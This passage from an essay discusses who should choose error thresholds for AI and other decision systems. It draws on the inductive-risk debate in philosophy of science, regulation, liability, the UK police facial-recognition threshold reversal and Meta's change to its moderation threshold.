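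This argument uses membership in group 2 as a proxy for not having a doctor, but some people in group 2 have one and some in group 1 don't. It is fairer and more accurate to base the ratio on the circumstance that causes the harm, much as a bank can set the fraud threshold for each purchase by its price. This is also less likely to break a law against treating people differently by race or sex, although using a circumstance that closely tracks race can still cause legal trouble.

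Sometimes it is better to make the mistake less harmful than to adjust the threshold. If a false accusation is twice as bad for an international student, the 98% threshold rises only to about 99%, so an honest student whose essay scores 99.5% would still be flagged. Do argues that a detector's score should justify a closer look but never a verdict. If a flag leads only to a conversation about the student's drafts, a false alarm means an awkward half hour for an honest student, international or not.

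## Who has the authority to set the tolerance

When patients and professionals disagree about how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, as they did in the bowel cancer survey, somebody has to decide whose view counts. One option is to leave that decision to the people who build the system, on the grounds that how much evidence is enough is a technical question. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether it is.

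### Whether evidence can settle the matter

According to the argument from inductive risk, evidence alone can't determine when to accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) points out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares two claims that a factory might test on a sample: that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. If each claim were 99% likely to be true, most people would ship the buckles and hold back the drug.

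Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves that question. He claims that accepting a hypothesis involves a judgment about harms, whether or not scientists notice it, and that ignoring this judgment leaves it to habit and chance.

*Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to the steps before the conclusion, using studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists in those studies had to decide whether borderline slides of rat livers showed tumors. Counting the borderline slides as tumors makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy could leave people exposed.

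The same thing can happen when a developer prepares training data for the screening clinic. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans clearly show disease and another 100 are doubtful. If the radiologists labeling them count the doubtful ones as disease, prevalence in the data rises from 2% to 3%. If everyone's odds of disease rise in proportion, a person who would have scored 3.4% now scores 5%. A clinic that flags people at 5% will then act as if r were about 29 instead of 19, although nobody there has changed their mind about the harms.

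The best-known reply to Rudner is that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor may want to give it to a child, and a vet to a pet monkey. Suppose the evidence makes it 99.9% likely that the batch is safe, but the doctor needs 99.99% and the vet needs only 99%. A scientist who declares the batch safe misleads the doctor, and one who declares it unsafe misleads the vet. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey would have the scientist report the 99.9% and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves.

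Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 99.9%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is 99.9%, which also requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considers this one of the most serious objections to his view and concedes that such difficulties may defeat it. He insists only that they can't save Rudner's view that scientists accept hypotheses once and for all.

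Rudner's objection is less serious than it sounds for an AI system, because a clinic can check the system's stated probabilities against outcomes and recalibrate them. But the clinic still has to accept somebody's definition of the outcome. The study of Epic's sepsis model, for example, used a definition that left out cases no doctor had noticed. Reporting probabilities therefore moves most, but not all, of the judgment about harm from the developer to the clinic.

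Experts also can't always pass on a probability in a form that others can use. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Many AI vendors are in the same position. A vendor that shows doctors a green, amber or red light instead of a percentage has chosen two thresholds for them.

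### The same argument in machine learning

In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) applies the debate to systems that sort cases into two classes, using the example of a bank that trains a model to approve or refuse loans. If the bank cares more about growth than security, it will treat refusing a good customer as a worse mistake than lending to a bad one, and if it cares more about security, it will do the reverse. Training on the same data with different costs for these mistakes produces different models. The developers cannot tell from the data which costs are right, so they have to make a social judgment about how much risk the model's users can bear.

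Karaca thinks that deciding whether a model's predictions match the test data well enough for a particular use requires a view about harm, but that measuring how often they match does not. This resembles Jeffrey's division of labor, and developers can move closer to his version than Karaca's example suggests. A developer who trains the model without weighting errors by their costs and supplies calibrated probabilities can let the bank choose the cost ratio and set the threshold.

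However, Karaca asks developers to consider the tolerance of a model's intended *users*. In Elkan's credit example, the user is the bank, but mistakes also harm applicants. Deciding whose losses to count can matter more than measuring any of them precisely. In the example, a wrongful refusal cost the bank 1 and a default cost it 5, which gave a threshold of 17%. Suppose a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant 3, because they lose a house or can't start a business. The total cost of a wrongful refusal is then 4, and the threshold rises to 4/9, or 44%. It would be somewhat lower if defaulting also hurt the borrower.

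Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that tools like COMPAS reflect values much as a judge's decisions do, because designing them requires people to make many trade-offs, some of which affect certain groups more than others. If so, a court that replaces a judge's opinion with a score is still relying on value judgments.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, objects that some arguments for treating every design choice as a moral one are too quick, because engineers often have good reasons that concern only accuracy. In a 1989 system for reading handwritten digits, for instance, the designers built in the knowledge that a digit stays the same when it moves slightly within the image. But they also made choices for other reasons, such as picking a measure of error partly because it made the mathematics workable. Sterkenburg concludes that both kinds of reason are always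 present, though the paper mostly sets aside the argument from inductive risk. This distinction helps in deciding what the public needs a say in, since patients have a stake in the clinic's cost ratio but few would want a vote on how the software processes pixels.

In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) make the most direct recent attack on Rudner and Douglas. They defend the ideal that social values should play no part in deciding whether evidence is sufficient. In their view, the long-run reliability of a scientific method justifies the conclusions drawn from it, and scientists can usually manage thresholds well enough by considering only reliability.

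An earlier draft, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (2025), gives several reasons not to adjust the cutoff for statistical significance to the stakes. Nobody can show that exactly 5% is right, but the cutoff can still be useful, just as the word "heap" is useful even though nobody can say exactly how many grains make one. Social values don't settle the exact number either. Someone who loosens the cutoff to 9% because missing a drug's side effect would be terrible still can't explain why it shouldn't be 9.01%. Shared cutoffs also let scientists compare and combine studies, which would be much harder if everyone adjusted the cutoff to the stakes. And if people may move the cutoff to reflect their values, something has to stop them from moving it until they get the answer they want.

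These are good reasons for scientists to keep a common standard when they report findings. They don't show that a hospital can set an AI system's threshold without considering harm, because, as Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue, judging that evidence supports a claim is different from deciding to act as if the claim were true. A government may sensibly act on weak evidence when waiting would be dangerous, and engineers use Newton's mechanics while knowing that it is false. A clinic that flags a person with a 5% chance of being sick is deciding to examine them. It isn't concluding that they are sick, since it expects 19 out of 20 such people not to be. Both sides of the philosophical dispute can therefore agree that the threshold for that decision depends on the harms, and that technical skill alone gives nobody the right to choose it.

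### Who decides in practice

Developers often set the tolerance by default, when they ship a system with a fixed operating point or a preset cutoff that few customers change. They usually know the system better than anyone else involved, but they know the least about its patients. A single company also can't know how bad each kind of mistake would be for every customer, just as Jeffrey's scientist couldn't know what each buyer would do with the vaccine.

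Sometimes the threshold doesn't reflect anyone's considered view. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, describes a lab technician who prepares blood test results with standard devices and procedures, without understanding the trade-offs built into them. Those trade-offs may reflect the values of a committee or of experts who set the standard long ago, rather than the technician's. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for this persistence. Magnus also imagines an engineer who rushes out software before a deadline, so its risks don't reflect even the engineer's values. The default cutoff of 0.50 in many decision models could easily survive for the same reasons.

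Deployers, such as hospitals, banks and police forces, are usually better placed than developers to set the tolerance. They know how common real cases are among the people they assess, what a flag leads to and how busy their staff are, and they can change the threshold when these change. But they can do this only if the developer lets them, and they have interests of their own. A hospital that loses money on follow-up examinations has a financial reason to prefer a high threshold, regardless of what is best for its patients.

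When both kinds of mistake would harm the same person, that person can sometimes decide. A patient who learns that her risk of cancer is 7% can choose whether to have a biopsy, and two patients with the same risk can reasonably choose differently. This applies Jeffrey's solution to individuals and avoids the need for a common ratio. It doesn't work when the mistakes harm different people. Neither the suspect nor the victim can set the threshold for a police search, because each would leave out the harm to the other.

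Among regulators, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has come close to setting numerical tolerances for particular products. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician also interpreting the images. The company's trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care sites and set targets of more than 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The trial included only about 200 true cases, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, and the true figure could be below the target.

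If 100 of 1,000 people had the disease, a system that exactly met both targets would miss 15 of them and raise about 158 false alarms. As with the surgeons' targets for trauma care, this ratio doesn't mean anyone considers a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial's targets applied to one product and one use, so they aren't a general standard for medical AI.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers many more uses but sets no error rates. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its provider must state that level in the instructions. The provider must also reduce risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Act thus makes the provider, usually the company selling the system, responsible for that judgment without specifying r.

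These duties were originally set to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves even more open in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, which explicitly doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance. NIST treats tolerance as specific to each use, subject to law and to industry or community norms, and expects organizations to define a reasonable level where none is established. This is sensible for a framework meant to cover both spam filters and surgery, but an organization can follow it carefully and still choose a ratio that suits nobody else.

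Courts can influence a threshold after something has gone wrong. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the US judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. If a $500 examination could prevent a $50,000 loss, skipping it is negligent when the loss is more than 1% likely. This is the same C/L rule that Ångström used for weather warnings.

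Liability can distort the threshold, however, because it reflects only the harms that people sue over. A family whose relative died of a missed cancer may sue, but hardly anyone sues over two weeks of worry after a false alarm. Suppose the clinic judges r to be 9, which means a threshold of 10%, but expects to pay average damages of $50,000 for each miss and $500 for each false alarm. The ratio of its legal costs is 100, so its lawyers would prefer a threshold of about 1%. If the clinic used that threshold, patients with a risk between 1% and 10% would have examinations that protect the clinic more than they help the patients.

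### The UK police threshold

UK police show what can happen when a system's users also control its threshold. Officers with a picture of a suspect can search for the face among more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The system returns possible matches that score above a threshold. Forces ran more than half a million such searches between 2018 and 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

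In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a Home Office-commissioned review by the National Physical Laboratory that the system was biased. Wrong matches were more likely when the person in the picture was a woman, was Black or was 40 or younger. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level that significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. In its own documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had reduced the bias, but objected to its "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

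The public learned of this only in December 2025, days after the Home Office had published new test results. At a low threshold, the laboratory had found wrong matches in 0.04% of searches for white people who weren't in the database, 4.0% of those for Asian people and 5.5% of those for Black people. For Black women, the rate was 9.9%, almost 100 times the rate for white women. The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances". Neither it nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using.

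The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm, in which independent testing had found no statistically significant bias. It planned to test the algorithm early in 2026. It also stressed that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it.

A better algorithm is the right remedy because it can reduce both kinds of mistake. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the system searches millions of faces for the closest resemblance, so its wrong matches tend to be the people an officer would find hardest to tell apart from the suspect. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a wrong match.

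The fall from 56% to 14% also can't show that the higher threshold was too high. For every 100 searches, 42 no longer returned a possible match, but some of those had returned only innocent people. If 4 of the 42 had included the real suspect, the lower threshold would add 38 useless results and 4 good ones, and it would be worth using only if losing a suspect were at least 9.5 times as bad as a wrong lead. If 20 had included the suspect, losing one would need to be only 1.1 times as bad. The police could have estimated the split by following up a sample of old searches. Wilding and Boffey report complaints about lost leads but no such estimate.

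There is a reasonable case for the lower threshold, because a missed match might leave a rapist free. But the police forces that argued for it would get the extra leads, while innocent people, disproportionately women and members of ethnic minorities, would be wrongly matched. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. His question should have been answered before the council reversed its decision.

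The law already required public bodies to look for such problems. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its live facial recognition software, which scans passers-by, was biased by race or sex. By September 2024, police chiefs had evidence about bias in the database system. The duty requires them to consider that evidence properly, but doesn't set a threshold.

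### Meta's change of threshold

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would raise its threshold for removing posts to reduce false alarms. Its systems would need much higher confidence before removing a post, and for less serious violations the company would generally wait for a user to report one. Meta said it had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every 10 removals might have been mistakes.

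In May 2025 Meta reported figures for both kinds of mistake. It said wrongful removals in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and it estimated how often users saw rule-breaking posts over the same period.

| Share of content views that broke the rule | Late 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
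| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% |

These increases amount to about one extra view of bullying and two or three extra views of graphic violence in every 10,000 views. The trade looks favorable on these figures. But nobody outside Meta can work out how many extra harmful views it accepted for each wrongful removal it avoided, because the fall in wrongful removals is a percentage without a count and the other figures are shares of all views.

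Meta had also narrowed its rules on hateful content in January. Posts that no longer broke the rules couldn't count as misses, even if they upset people as much as before. A fair comparison of the two periods would require judging a sample of posts from both by the same rules. The people who benefit because their harmless posts stay up are also often not the people who face more abuse.

### What would make a choice legitimate

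If no profession has a natural right to choose r, a person or organization would have to earn the authority to do so. Three plausible requirements are that the threshold is public, that the people who suffer from the mistakes have a say, and that someone can appeal, though each is more complicated than it sounds.

Rudner thought that scientists could come closer to objectivity by being precise about the value judgments they make, and an operator can do the same by publishing its cost ratio. Publishing only the cutoff isn't enough, because nobody could judge a police threshold of 0.6 without knowing how many wrong matches and missed suspects it produces, and for whom. A useful notice would state the action that follows a flag, the number of each kind of mistake per 10,000 cases, the error rates for different groups, and the reasons for accepting those errors.

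The usual objection to publicity, that it helps people cheat, is a good reason to keep a spam filter's exact cutoff secret, because spammers could adjust their messages until they got through. It is a poor reason to hide the error rates, which are of little help to a spammer. It is an even weaker reason to hide the police database's threshold, since knowing it wouldn't change the face in a picture that officers already have. Secrecy also keeps information from other overseers. William Webster, the commissioner responsible for biometrics and surveillance cameras, said in response to the Home Office's results that oversight requires research to be published promptly.

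The people who bear the mistakes should have a voice in setting the tolerance. Philadelphia's probation agency set its 10-to-1 ratio more openly than most, but it apparently consulted neither the people on probation nor the families of murder victims. Consulting only one of these groups would probably skew the ratio in a predictable direction. If the agency consulted both, they might not agree, but it would learn the range of reasonable ratios, which is often enough to decide.

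A majority vote can leave a minority unprotected. Suppose police lower their threshold for a match, which makes each of 100,000 residents safer by 1 unit but harms 1,000 of them by 50 units each through wrongful questioning. The total benefit is twice the total harm, and 99% of residents would vote for the change. If the 1,000 mostly come from one minority, they will lose every such vote. The people affected therefore need some protection as well as a say, such as a maximum rate of wrong matches that applies to the worst-affected group and not just to the average.

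The people affected by the mistakes shouldn't automatically have the final say either. If taken literally, the patients' answers in the bowel cancer survey would have sent everyone for a colonoscopy. Those responsible for setting the tolerance can reasonably depart from what people ask for, provided they explain which harm they think people have overlooked and let them respond.

An appeal can correct a single mistake, and a pattern of successful appeals can show that the threshold is wrong. But people can appeal only against mistakes they know about. Under setting A, the clinic's 980 false alarms all come to light at the follow-up examination, while the 20 people it misses may not find out for years. If the clinic adjusted its threshold in response to complaints, it would hear mostly from people with false alarms and would gradually move toward setting B, even if a miss were 50 times as bad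 as a false alarm. It also needs to use its checks on a sample of unflagged people, which can find missed tumors.

In policing, even false alarms can stay hidden. A person whose custody photo appeared in a search may never learn of it, and an officer who knocks on the door may not mention the software. The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, and he says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He knew about the match and took the force to court, which few people in his position could afford to do. If forces had to tell people when a match led officers to them, those people could appeal without a lawsuit.

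People also need enough information to argue an appeal. In the Wisconsin case that Biddle examines, Eric Loomis objected to his sentence partly because the maker of COMPAS kept its method secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use the score, with written warnings about its limits, and noted that Loomis could check the answers that went into it. But because he couldn't check how COMPAS weighed those answers, he could have corrected a wrong date or conviction but not argued that the system flagged too many people like him.

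Only the second kind of challenge contests the threshold itself. The Police Chiefs' Council heard something like an appeal in 2024, and it took only a month, but only the forces could bring it. If people at risk of a wrong match had had the same right, the council would have had to show them how many suspects the lower threshold found and how many innocent people it flagged.
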